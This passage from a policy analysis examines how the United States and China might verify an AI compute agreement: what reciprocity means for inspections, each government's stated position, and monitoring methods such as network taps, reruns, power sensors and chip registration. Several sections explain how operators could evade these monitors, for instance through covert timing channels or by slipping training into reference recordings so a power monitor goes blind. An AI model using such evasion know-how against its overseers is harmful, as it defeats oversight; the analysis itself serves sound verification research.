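Unequal powers have made arms control agreements before. In the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, Japan accepted a battleship fleet three fifths the size of the American or British one. When the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963, the United States had several times as many nuclear weapons. Neither treaty required inspections. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty did, but by then the Soviet Union had caught up in nuclear weapons.

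## What do Washington and Beijing each mean by reciprocity?

The INF Treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union each monitor one of the other's missile plants, and both could call that a fair exchange. American and Chinese chip fleets differ so much in size and openness that the two governments could disagree about whether a similar exchange was fair. Reciprocity could mean that both sides follow the same rules, gain the same assurance, or bear the same burden.

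### Visits to large clusters

Suppose an agreement lets each side visit the other's clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents. Nobody seems to have published a count of these clusters by country. Assuming that half of each fleet is in such clusters and that they average 50,000 H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's totals for the end of 2025 imply 142 clusters for the five American hyperscalers and 11 for Chinese companies. If the Chinese clusters averaged half that size, there would be 22 of them.

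If inspectors visited every declared cluster once a year under the same rules for both countries, American companies would host about 13 times as many visits as Chinese ones.

The same assurance would mean that each side has an equal chance of catching a violation. A forbidden training run needs only one cluster, so for a 90 percent chance of visiting the right one, Beijing would have to visit 128 of the 142 American clusters and Washington 10 of the 11 Chinese ones. Hidden clusters could reverse this imbalance. For example, Beijing might use building permits and local newspapers to narrow its search to 20 suspicious American buildings, while Washington might have 100 candidates in China. If the hidden cluster is on the list, a 90 percent chance of finding it would take Beijing 18 visits and Washington 90.

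The simplest way to place an equal burden on both countries is to allow each the same number of visits. With 11 visits each, Washington could see every large Chinese cluster, while Beijing would have an 8 percent chance of reaching any particular large American one.

| Meaning of reciprocity | Visits to American sites | Visits to Chinese sites | Chance of reaching one particular declared cluster |
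|---|---|---|---|
| Same rules | 142 | 11 | 100 percent for both |
| Same assurance, including hidden clusters | 146 | 100 | 90 percent for both |
| Same cost, as an equal quota | 11 | 11 | 8 percent for Beijing, 100 percent for Washington |

The result for assurance depends heavily on the invented lists of suspicious buildings. The United States has many more large data centers, which could make Beijing's list longer. If that list also had 100 buildings, American sites would receive 218 visits.

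The United States would host more visits in most of these cases, but China would probably reveal more per visit. Epoch AI's public catalog covers a much smaller share of China's computing power than of the world's, so Chinese inspectors would often visit buildings that are already publicly listed, while American inspectors mostly would not. Serial numbers recorded in a Chinese cluster might also help US investigators trace smuggled Nvidia chips to the middlemen who bought them. The United States might still reveal more in total, because the part of its fleet that is on no public map is larger than China's entire fleet.

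### How each government talks about it

Chinese officials use the word "reciprocity" but say little about what it requires. On September 28, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the AI dialogue was part of a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity," according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). This official position is consistent with any row of the table.

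In late August, Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, set more specific terms for the talks. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that the account said the United States would have to prove that its AI companies faced the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before any "substantive" discussion. The account also accused Washington of trying to make its safety boundaries the global default. It often signals official thinking but does not speak for the foreign ministry.

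Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, writing as a scholar, makes a similar complaint. Reciprocity is the first of Cai's three principles for cooperation, and Cai uses it to mean exchanging incident reports and testing methods. Cai says China would not accept "compliance frameworks defined unilaterally by the US," according to aisafetychina's translation in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. For Cai and Yuyuantantian, then, reciprocity depends partly on who writes the rules, so Beijing might reject even a favorable inspection quota if Washington had drafted it alone.

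American officials talk more about transparency. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent, after proposing the system in September, said it was very important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. In May, he had said the two countries would not be having the same discussions if China were as far ahead as the United States is, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. On that view, the talks depend on an American lead, which is an awkward basis for equal duties. Neither government appears to have taken a public position on visits to the other's chip clusters.

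### The American case that equal rules favor China

An American company that broke an agreement would risk much more than a Chinese company that broke it with its government's approval, so the same rules could restrain American companies more. Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, describes China's approach to AI as state-led (Seth, 2026, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep its lead*). This is a US official's view of how China develops AI, and it supports the first point only if Beijing would use its control to cheat.

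Some analysts expect China to act in bad faith even before there is an agreement. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, predicts that Beijing will not negotiate honestly about AI safety. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he recommends narrow talks with maximum pressure through export controls. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel describes a vocal camp in Washington that thinks China concedes very little in direct talks and benefits from prolonging them.

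Kimmel, a former US diplomat, also gives an example that supports the skeptics. In 2015 both governments promised not to support hacking that stole trade secrets to help their own companies. The agreement was short-lived, and nobody could enforce it because it depended on intent, which neither side trusted the other to judge.

That failure is a better argument for careful drafting than for refusing equal rules, because an inspector can count accelerators without judging anyone's intentions. The complaint about delay is also weaker here than in some other negotiations, because American companies can keep building during the talks and are adding far more computing power than Chinese companies.

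A stronger reply is that Washington would probably learn more than Beijing from equal visits because it starts with less information, even though it might well still know less about China than Beijing knows about the United States. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former US officials make a similar case for the AI dialogue, which they say offers insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. If Washington refused equal rules because they left a gap in knowledge, it would keep the wider gap it has now.

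This reply works for an agreement that only provides warning, such as Daley's. If an agreement also capped computing power, the United States would be giving up capacity in return for a Chinese promise that is harder to verify than its own, and the skeptics would have a much better case.

### The Chinese case that openness costs the weaker side more

Chinese officials and scholars made this argument about nuclear weapons long before they discussed AI. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, but it does not publish how many it has. Li Bin, an arms control scholar at Tsinghua University, has argued that a small nuclear force is safer when an attacker is unsure of its size.

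Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 100 missiles and a surprise attack destroys 95 percent of those the attacker can locate. Five survive if the attacker knows where they all are, but about 34 survive if the locations of 30 are unknown. A country with 1,500 missiles could reveal every location and still have 75 left after the same attack.

Chinese diplomats have cited the difference in size between the nuclear arsenals as a reason to stay out of negotiations. In July 2020 Fu Cong, then head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, said China would gladly join nuclear talks with Washington and Moscow if the United States first came down to China's level, but added that he knew this would not happen. Kimmel thinks China's current nuclear buildup is the closest parallel to AI, because Beijing appears to be racing for parity instead of negotiating limits while it is behind.

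The comparison between AI chips and missiles is imperfect because China does not need hidden chips to deter an attack, and its government already publishes a national total for AI computing power, which it has never done for warheads.

A list of locations could still be dangerous. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that a government that fears its rival is close to a decisive AI advantage might consider cyber or physical attacks on data centers. On the assumptions above, if each country lost five large clusters, China would lose nearly half of its total and the United States less than 4 percent. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers mutual transparency about key strategic capabilities difficult in the near term (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*). Sun was discussing nuclear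 weapons and military AI, and Beijing has not said whether it regards large commercial clusters in the same way.

Export controls give China a more immediate reason for secrecy. US officials could use a list of the chips in Chinese data centers to decide which companies and parts to restrict next. The Cairo Review's 2025 essay recounts that experts first proposed controlling computing power as a general safeguard against AI misuse, and that Washington then applied the idea to China in its October 2022 export controls. Chinese officials could reasonably expect Washington to use a chip count against China in the same way.

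In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Tsinghua researcher Dong Ting (2026) argues that American safety terms have doubled as tools of industrial policy, "giving export controls a respectable name." This is Dong's own view. President Xi Jinping stated the official version more generally in July, when he opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and "placing one country's security over that of others," as quoted by Jewish World Review.

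A bill by Senator Tom Cotton would require location tracking on advanced American chips and make exporters report any that had been diverted or tampered with. This monitoring would be one-sided, because exporters would learn where their chips were in China while Beijing would learn nothing about chips in the United States. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a similar bill by 42 votes to 0. The Chinese government said that Cotton's bill and similar measures would severely undermine the international trade order. The bill would not replace an agreement, because tracking would not cover Huawei's Ascend chips.

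Besides restricting how governments use declared information, negotiators could limit what inspectors see. Lawfare describes cryptographic methods that would let one government confirm a calculation on the other's private data without seeing it. These methods could check a total, but they could not show that the records included every building.

Secrecy has also not prevented export controls on China, though it helped Huawei obtain dies from TSMC and still protects the middlemen who supply Huawei's memory. Washington has little reason to respect secrecy used to evade its controls, while Beijing regards the controls as illegitimate. An agreement on chips would have to work without resolving this dispute.

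### Chinese work on AI verification

Some of the Chinese scholars who criticize the controls also support verification. Dong disagrees that trust has to come first, noting that Cold War rivals used seismic monitors, satellites and inspectors so that they did not have to rely on goodwill. Dong concedes that a safety pledge without outside verification would not reassure Washington much, and says the checks should be "continuous, independent and jointly designed."

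Dong's proposals concern AI models more than chips. They include rigorous tests before release and tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Such records could help show what a declared cluster was running.

The Safe AI Forum paper of November 2026 has Chinese coauthors including Song Yuxin, Lu Chuanying, Zhang Xueyu and Wang Dong. Shih and colleagues discuss verification through oversight, proofs and computing infrastructure, and consider how the two countries could develop the mechanisms in a way that both trust. Developing them this way would answer Cai's objection to rules written in Washington, although the paper represents its authors' views and not either government's position.

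Lu's earlier work shows that the two positions are compatible. Lu and Cai (2025), in *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition*, describe US policy as increasingly systematic in its use of sanctions, yet they recommend cooperation on AI risk research and crisis management. (This coauthor is Cai Yue, not Cai Cuihong.)

Joint design would need more Chinese specialists than the field seems to have. The attendees of a workshop on verifying AI treaties in Berkeley, California, about 40 people, concluded that the corresponding research community in mainland China was "essentially nonexistent," according to nacicankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*. Chinese officials would have an obvious reason to distrust the devices if American engineers designed them all.

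### What a warning is worth to each side

The argument that openness burdens the weaker side omits the information that side receives. In Daley's reference case, each government learns in advance about the other's large training runs. If both countries used the same share of their fleets for such runs, and the runs were of similar size, Beijing would receive about 13 warnings for every one it gave.

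Beijing has a practical use for early notice of large training runs. Bloomberg has reported that Chinese officials worry someone could turn Anthropic's Mythos, an AI model very good at finding software flaws, against their country. If China learned of a run of 10^27 operations on 100,000 H100-equivalents when it began, it would have most of a year to strengthen its computer networks, though it would still have to guess what the finished model could do.

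China may care less about this than its position suggests. Chan testified to a US House committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks). If Chan is right, they may see more danger in letting American inspectors into their data centers than in an American training run.

The obvious American objection is that a leader gains little from telling its rival its plans. Domino Theory quotes McGuire as wanting to "expand the U.S. lead in AI as much as possible," and giving advance notice of every large run would not help with that.

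One answer is that the American lead in models is much smaller than the lead in chips. Chan puts the best Chinese models several months or more behind, despite the huge difference in computing power, so Washington has something to learn from even a few Chinese warnings. The Cairo Review's essay suggests another answer, that believing a rival is ahead could itself cause a conflict. Warnings might calm that fear by replacing rumors with facts, or make it worse if they showed Beijing a long series of runs it could not match.

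*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) quotes McGuire as favoring agreements that would bring "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities" as well as constraints on China. He disagrees with supporters of an early bargain mainly about how much pressure should precede a deal.

### Does Beijing demand relief from chip controls?

Washington may want something else in return if it gives more warnings than it receives, and so may Beijing if its inspections reveal more. Chip controls are the obvious thing to trade, but the US government has kept them out of the talks. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the September discussions excluded controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and Stan reported that they had not come up in May either.

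The best evidence that China wants to link export controls to AI talks comes from the 2024 Geneva dialogue. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, describes the Chinese delegation as foreign policy experts who were "motivated to lift export controls," while the Americans brought technical specialists. But in 2026 Chinese officials do not appear to have publicly made relief from the controls a condition for AI talks.

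Xiao Qian, another Tsinghua scholar, comes closest to asking for restraint. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao says it would help to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue, but does not call for removing existing ones. Xiao also notes that Beijing has not publicly set out a clear agenda.

| Speaker | Status | What the speaker asks for | Is chip relief a condition? |
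|---|---|---|---|
| Guo Jiakun | Official | Respect, fairness and reciprocity | Not stated |
| Yuyuantantian | Semi-official | Proof that US companies face the same rules | Not among the reported terms |
| Cai Cuihong | Scholar's own view | Mutual exchange, without rules set by Washington | Not stated |
| Dong Ting | Scholar's own view | Jointly designed verification | Not stated |
| Xiao Qian | Scholar's own view | No new restrictions just before talks | No |

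Events in 2026 also suggest that the talks can survive new controls. The US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Xiao had advised against such a step, but the meeting went ahead. China also proposed export controls, on October 16, covering 23 AI technologies, including some used in computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The two governments were making progress on their system for reporting incidents at the time, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026).

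Beijing has not accepted all the chips it could have. According to researchers at Fudan University, Washington approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200s each, or up to about 750,000 in total, but Chinese customs was still blocking them in September. Washington would therefore gain little by offering more H200s. Newer chips or chipmaking equipment might interest Beijing more.

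American analysts disagree about whether to offer China a trade. Domino Theory reports that the journalist Sebastian Mallaby would consider loosening controls in exchange for a safety pact, while the industry analyst Paul Triolo warns that a campaign to deny China technology will make technical talks harder. The Carnegie Endowment's commentary rejects any "chips for safety" deal. MacCarthy and Schonander also oppose a trade and want each country to adopt safety measures for its own reasons, without waiting for the other. Sheehan (2026) calls this approach "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*.

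Working in parallel suits the exchange of testing methods, because a government loses little if it shares a method and gets nothing back. It is much less suitable for chip inspections, because few governments would open their largest clusters to a rival's inspectors without a firm promise of similar access.

Negotiators would also find it harder to keep export controls out of talks on counting chips than out of talks on incidents. On December 3, senators asked Nvidia's chief executive how many of its chips had reached China illegally. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) examines what remains unanswered. An honest Chinese declaration of its chip fleet would provide much of the answer, so Beijing might well ask for something in return at that point in the talks, though it has not so far.

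## Can inspections and monitoring devices make up for unequal openness?

Even if Washington and Beijing agreed on terms that both considered fair and exchanged fleet declarations, each would still have to check the other's data centers, whose owners would want to keep their models, code and customers' data secret. Two reports from July 2025 describe how such checks could work, one by Baker and colleagues and the other, *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues. Harack and colleagues judge that governments cannot yet verify rules about what data centers compute, but could after five years of serious effort.

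A thorough check of one data center would probably combine human inspectors for oversight, cryptographic records for proof and on-site devices as infrastructure. Shih and colleagues treat these three approaches as complementary.

### How to check a declared site

Suppose the owner of a declared data center with 50,000 H100-equivalents says the facility only answers users' questions and trains no models. The procedure below combines the two 2025 reports with newer designs, and nobody has yet carried out all of it.

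Inspectors begin by comparing serial numbers in a random sample of racks with the declaration. They put tamper-evident seals on the servers and install cameras, so that nobody can remove chips later without leaving a trace. Baker and colleagues would also borrow a practice from nuclear inspectors, who visit plants during construction to look for hidden rooms. This step shows that the declared chips exist and stay where they are, but not what they are running or whether someone has altered their circuits.

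Technicians then route every cable that leaves the building through a network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a line. The tap turns the data into hashes, short strings of characters that change completely if anyone alters the data. The inspectors receive only the hashes, which they cannot use to reconstruct the data, and the owner keeps the originals. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) adds an optical splitter that gives the owner a copy of everything the inspectors receive, so the owner can confirm that no secrets leave with the hashes.

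An owner might try to get information past the tap by hiding it in the timing of data packets or in unused parts of their headers. The device blocks both methods by re-timing the packets and overwriting the headers with random numbers. If one side chose these numbers alone, it could use them to send messages, so each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

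The hidden channels do not have to close completely. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Sending it out would take about 250 years at 1,000 bits a second and about three months at a million bits a second. The same model would fit on a drive in a technician's pocket, however, so the taps are of little use without guards at the doors. The taps also do not prevent a secret training run inside the building, and only make it hard to get the results out.

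Inspectors next choose some of the hashes at random, and the owner must submit the original data to a secure facility. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center that both governments build and guard. Baker and colleagues describe a small "trusted cluster" where the inspecting side supplies and runs the machines, while the owner's side controls the doors and limits how much information leaves. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, proposes keeping confidential data at the monitored site and checking it there.

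The machines in the facility recompute each hash to confirm that the owner has not changed the data, then rerun the declared work and compare the results. AI chips do not always produce the same output twice, because adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) therefore accepts small numerical differences, which lets the method work on ordinary hardware. Inspectors learn only whether the results match. If one record in a thousand came from forbidden work and a rerun always exposed it, 3,000 random samples would have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one.

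A successful rerun shows that the declared work produced the recorded results, but not that the chips did nothing else in the remaining time. Baker and colleagues warn that an owner might also be able to fake the records of a training run that never took place, so inspectors would need further tests.

The last step is to account for the chips' time. Sensors measure how much power the chips draw, and inspectors use this to estimate how much computing the chips did and compare it with what the declared work required. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes a supporting check in which a block of test data sits in a chip's fast memory and the chip must run a calculation on it at random times. If the owner had moved the test data elsewhere to free the memory, the answer would come late.

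If this accounting has a 10 percent margin of error, the work of 5,000 chips could go unnoticed at the site in the example. Those chips would need about 19 months for a training run of 10^26 operations. Across all declared sites, the same margin would equal 110,000 H100-equivalents in China, enough for such a run in 26 days, and 1.4 million in the United States, enough for one in two days. But the sites would have to exchange large amounts of data to use those chips together, and the taps would record that traffic. Power sensors are therefore much more useful with taps than alone.

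### Devices inside the chips and devices outside them

Many AI chips already have security features that could report what they run. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. Confidential computing encrypts data in use and issues a signed statement of which program ran. Baker and colleagues list Nvidia, Google and Huawei among the companies that have introduced or announced versions of it.

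Google has already used such features in an audit. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how AVERI, an independent evaluation institute, tested Google's Gemini model with questions Google never saw. Both parties approved the testing code, and the encrypted questions and model were then loaded into a protected part of Google's hardware. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers, and it never saw the model's internal numbers. This shows that two cooperating organizations can run a test without exposing their secrets to each other, but a Chinese inspector would have to trust hardware that Google controls.

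The built-in features give the most direct view of what a chip is computing and need no extra equipment, but their security record is mixed. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and a competitor's versions of these technologies. Owners usually cannot repair a flaw in the hardware, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

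A government that designed the chip, or could give orders to its designer, might have built in a way to produce false reports. Harack and colleagues say nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Inspectors could take apart a sample of chips, but they would have to assume the rest were the same.

External devices avoid some of these problems because they do not need to be fast or advanced. A power sensor or a simple tap can use older chips, which the two countries could manufacture together. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design and install such devices with as little as several months of focused work, while new features inside AI chips would take years to reach enough of the chips in use. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, each side relies on its own processors, so neither has to trust one made by the other, and both can inspect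 the simple optical parts between them.

External devices, however, give only indirect evidence of what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues think the devices suit agreements that can tolerate a small amount of undeclared computing. The strongest taps would read traffic between individual chips, which would require changes to the hardware around them. If each side paid for the devices at its own sites in proportion to its chip fleet, American companies would pay about 13 times as much as Chinese ones.

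### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed for China. The US government had agreed about two weeks earlier to let sales resume. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and American experts' claims that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely, but it published no technical evidence. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and a few days later its security chief wrote that they had no kill switches either and that adding them would be a mistake.

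Beijing may have had another motive, since it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, so the summons is weak evidence that officials had found a real danger in the H20. It is better evidence of how China would respond to an American reporting feature, because officials could raise the same objection whether they feared the feature or only wanted a pretext. The objection is more plausible now that a House committee has approved a bill to require location tracking.

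In the dispute, a chip's owner feared its foreign designer. An inspector in China would more often face the opposite problem, with Huawei designing the chip and Washington having to trust the chip's reports. American officials would probably not trust them, because they have restricted Huawei's telecommunications equipment for years on security grounds.

Chinese officials could make the same accusation against an American-built tap in a Huawei data center. Baker and colleagues suggest that both countries use the same simple, published design, scan the devices, and take apart a random sample. These precautions are much more practical for a tap than for an H20 chip. They would make it easier to recognize when a government was using the accusation as an excuse, although they would not satisfy that government.

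### Would the devices work on TPUs and Ascends?

There appears to be no published test of these devices on a TPU or an Ascend. How well they would work probably depends on where they are attached.

The type of chip should matter little for a tap on the cables leaving a data center, because Google and Huawei both use standard network equipment to connect to the outside world. The tap would record traffic from either company's chips. Inside the cluster, Google links its TPUs through a network of its own design, and Huawei does the same for Ascends in its largest systems, so engineers could not simply reuse a tap designed for Nvidia's links on either network.

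Power sensors can measure any chip, but the readings mean different things on different models. Inspectors would need recordings of permitted work on each model, and perhaps new ones after major software updates. This would be laborious in both countries, because American companies use chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, and Chinese companies use chips from Huawei, Cambricon, T-Head and Nvidia.

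Rerunning work is harder. The simplest check on an Ascend's results is to repeat the calculation on another Ascend, but if Huawei had altered both chips in the same way, both might give the same false answer. Baker and colleagues suggest converting the owner's program to run on the inspecting side's hardware. Imitating one chip in software on another would be more exact, but one expert told them it would take about 10,000 times as much computing, so inspectors could do it only for tiny samples.

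A joint facility would also need an exemption from US export rules before it could properly check either fleet. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Ascend chips could violate those rules, and Chinese engineers need US permission to work with the best Nvidia chips.

### The state of testing in late 2026

The most detailed published result for a power-based check comes from a single Nvidia H200. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor around the chip's power cable and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson fitted a statistical model to permitted work, in this case answering questions and idling, without using any examples of AI training. The model flagged anything that differed from the permitted work.

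Kimpson then tried to hide training in five ways, such as alternating it with permitted work. The model flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches that contained training. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds. These results compare well with those of two earlier studies that Kimpson cites, in which software learned to recognize training from examples. That software was 97 or 98 percent accurate in ordinary tests, but its detection rate fell below 50 percent against some disguises it had not learned.

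A serious weakness of the method is that inspectors have to record the permitted work on the owner's hardware. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of reference recordings, the monitor completely stopped detecting one kind of hidden training, with no sign that anything was wrong. Testing the monitor with undisguised training would not reveal the problem, because the monitor would still catch that almost every time. Inspectors would therefore have to control what the chip was doing while they made the recordings.

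False alarms would also be a problem in a large data center. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but at that rate 50,000 chips would produce about 5,700 an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips raising them together, as a large training run would probably cause, but nobody has tested this. Kimpson used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, far smaller than the leading models, and did not test the monitor against an owner who had studied it and adjusted the disguise.

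Two companies are testing complete systems. Both describe their own work, and both have an interest in attracting support for the field.

| | Amodo | Lucid Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One rack of Nvidia H200s | Two servers, each with eight Nvidia H100s |
| Main method | Network taps and rerunning a model's work | Signed reports on location, power use and the loaded model, checked against a list of declared jobs |
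| Who tries to defeat it | Not stated | The government-funded institute that hosts the servers |
| Published results from the pilot | None | None |

Amodo, which describes itself as a hardware engineering firm in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, hosted the H200 that Kimpson used. Its pilot is closer to the tap-and-rerun procedure than Lucid's is, but the description of the pilot includes no error rates.

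Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a more specific design. A separate board starts before each server, checks that server's software and signs the power readings. Other devices restrict network traffic, and the chips' own security features report which model is loaded. The design therefore combines external devices with built-in reporting, which rivals would find hard to trust. Lucid aims to estimate the amount of computing from power readings to within 10 percent, the margin of error used in the example above.

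The best feature of Lucid Computing's plan is that the host institute will choose the attacks without showing the company its test plan, and will publish the results even if the system fails. The company expects the project to take 18 months. It acknowledges that the system is not good enough for a treaty, and that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to 100,000 accelerators.

Lucid also reports Amodo's grades for progress across the field. The algorithms have advanced well, but work is not on track for securing the machines that do the rerunning, confirming that taps are correctly installed, or guarding the sites. Attempts to defeat the rerunning method have not begun. The grades are more believable because they reflect poorly on the companies' own field.

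*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May workshop with over 100 researchers and engineers, similarly finds that many of the methods are not ready for use at scale. Current confidential computing is usually impractical for the largest models. Zero-knowledge proofs, which could confirm a calculation without revealing its data, have historically taken far more computing than the calculation itself, though researchers are narrowing the gap.

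### Known sites and unknown ones

Even devices that worked perfectly would check only the data centers where they are installed. Cankaya and colleagues exclude undeclared computing from the scope of their design, and Lucid says it cannot verify such computing either. The devices can therefore show that a declaration is correct, but not that it is complete.

Inspections and monitoring devices help a little with completeness. A developer who wanted to run a secret project would have to obtain hidden chips, because they could not borrow time on declared chips or take chips from a sealed rack. But strict monitoring also makes hidden chips more attractive. A commenter on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute* argued that forcing every calculation to be exactly repeatable would slow most work so much that owners would move it to unmonitored hardware. Another replied that repeatable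 results are already normal under fixed conditions. The cost of monitoring therefore affects completeness too, and the working draft they were discussing sets a target of less than 10 percent of the cost of the hardware, and preferably less than 1 percent.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that the proposals focus more on controlling known chips than on finding hidden ones. They also expect efforts to find hidden chips to fail first as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls. This limit affects both countries, but it matters more to Washington because there is less public information about where Chinese chips are than about American ones.

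### Registering new chips at the factory

One remedy is to register each accelerator before it leaves the factory and track it until its owner scraps it. Inspectors could then choose chips from the register at random and ask to see them. Suppose Huawei registered the 1.5 million Ascends it was expected to make in 2026 and secretly diverted 45,000 of them, equivalent to about 26,000 H100s. A request for 100 randomly chosen chips would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one that Huawei could not show the inspectors.

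Registration therefore makes completeness almost as easy to check as correctness, as long as no chips leave the factory unregistered. Inspectors could guard against unregistered chips by watching the gates of the packaging plants, where workers join the silicon dies to their memory. They would not need to see the production lines. Inspectors at Votkinsk similarly counted missiles as they left the plant. Owners would also have to hand over broken chips. Otherwise, they could claim that every missing chip had been scrapped.

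The register would miss existing chips, but new chips would soon outnumber them. If registration had begun in January 2026, Huawei's expected output that year would have made up about 44 percent of the total, counting that output and the chips Epoch AI attributed to Chinese companies at the end of 2025. Smuggled chips would lower the share.

American companies would have to register far more chips, but China would reveal more secrets. Its chips are increasingly made in domestic factories, where inspectors might learn how many dies are defective or find sanctioned equipment and smuggled memory. Most American-designed chips come from TSMC in Taiwan, which already keeps sales records. But Taiwan would almost certainly refuse to admit officials from Beijing, so China would have to accept inspectors from other countries or count the chips when they arrive in the United States.

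### Challenge inspections

Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to undeclared sites. Baker and colleagues consider these visits only a supplement to other methods, because someone first has to find a suspicious building.

The owner of a hidden cluster might have time to remove the chips. Ten thousand H100s would fill about 1,250 standard servers, which a large crew could load onto trucks. The crew could hardly remove the electrical substation and cooling plant. Finding these would justify more questions, though it would not prove a violation. An innocent owner could often resolve the suspicion without opening every room by showing that the building's power connection was too small for a large cluster.

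China would probably face more of these demands relative to the size of its fleet, because American analysts have fewer public records for ruling buildings out. It also has more to fear from accidental discoveries inspectors might make, such as smuggled Nvidia chips. The United States would have the harder legal problem, since an American owner could insist on a warrant. Both governments would want to protect military sites, but the agreement would be much weaker if either could refuse access to any building by calling it a military site.

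China already admits some foreign inspectors. *Local detours on a narrow path* points to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear facilities there alongside Chinese regulators. Those visits show that Beijing can accept routine inspections under a treaty, but they provide little evidence of whether it would accept surprise visits to undeclared sites. The chemical weapons treaty lets members demand such visits, but none has ever done so.

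### Protecting employees who report violations

Employees might know about a hidden cluster long before a satellite or an inspector found it. Baker and colleagues propose letting staff see, in confidence, what their employer has declared, and meet regularly with inspectors in person. Because the meetings would be regular, attending one would not reveal to the employer who had something to report. The agreement could also reward reports and limit them to violations, so that employees did not give away other secrets.

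The chance that someone reports a violation depends heavily on how many people know about it. If 300 people knew and each independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 95 percent. With 30 people, it would be 26 percent. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google named 1,254 for Gemini, but a government could choose a smaller and more loyal group for a secret project. Baker and colleagues also expect automation to reduce the number of people needed to develop AI.

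Beijing would have to make the larger change by exempting such reports from its broad espionage law, and employees might still doubt that the police would respect the exemption. Washington would need a similar exemption for people who work on classified computing, and American companies could sue over trade secrets. Reports should therefore go to a joint secretariat instead of the rival government. Even then, Washington should expect fewer reports from China than from the United States, and should not treat a lack of reports as evidence that China is complying.

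### Introducing the duties at different speeds

The two governments can accept duties in stages. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends starting with a partial system that governments can strengthen quickly once they have the political will. They could begin by inspecting only the largest clusters, which are the hardest to hide, and lower the size threshold as monitoring devices improve.

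This order would place most of the early burden on American companies. Only one of the three Chinese sites in Epoch AI's catalog has more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, while American companies have many such sites. Factory registration would demand more from China at first. Negotiators could pair the two, with American companies opening their largest clusters while Chinese factories began to register new chips. Each stage could begin only after both sides had completed the one before, to keep either from collecting its benefits and then stopping.

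They could also delay some checks. Harack and colleagues suggest that governments may tolerate more scrutiny if it comes later, once the secrets have lost value. Taps allow this because inspectors can receive a hash of the data today and ask for the data itself a year later. A year would be far too long for Daley's agreement, which is meant to give early warning of large training runs, so that delay would suit only checks on routine work.

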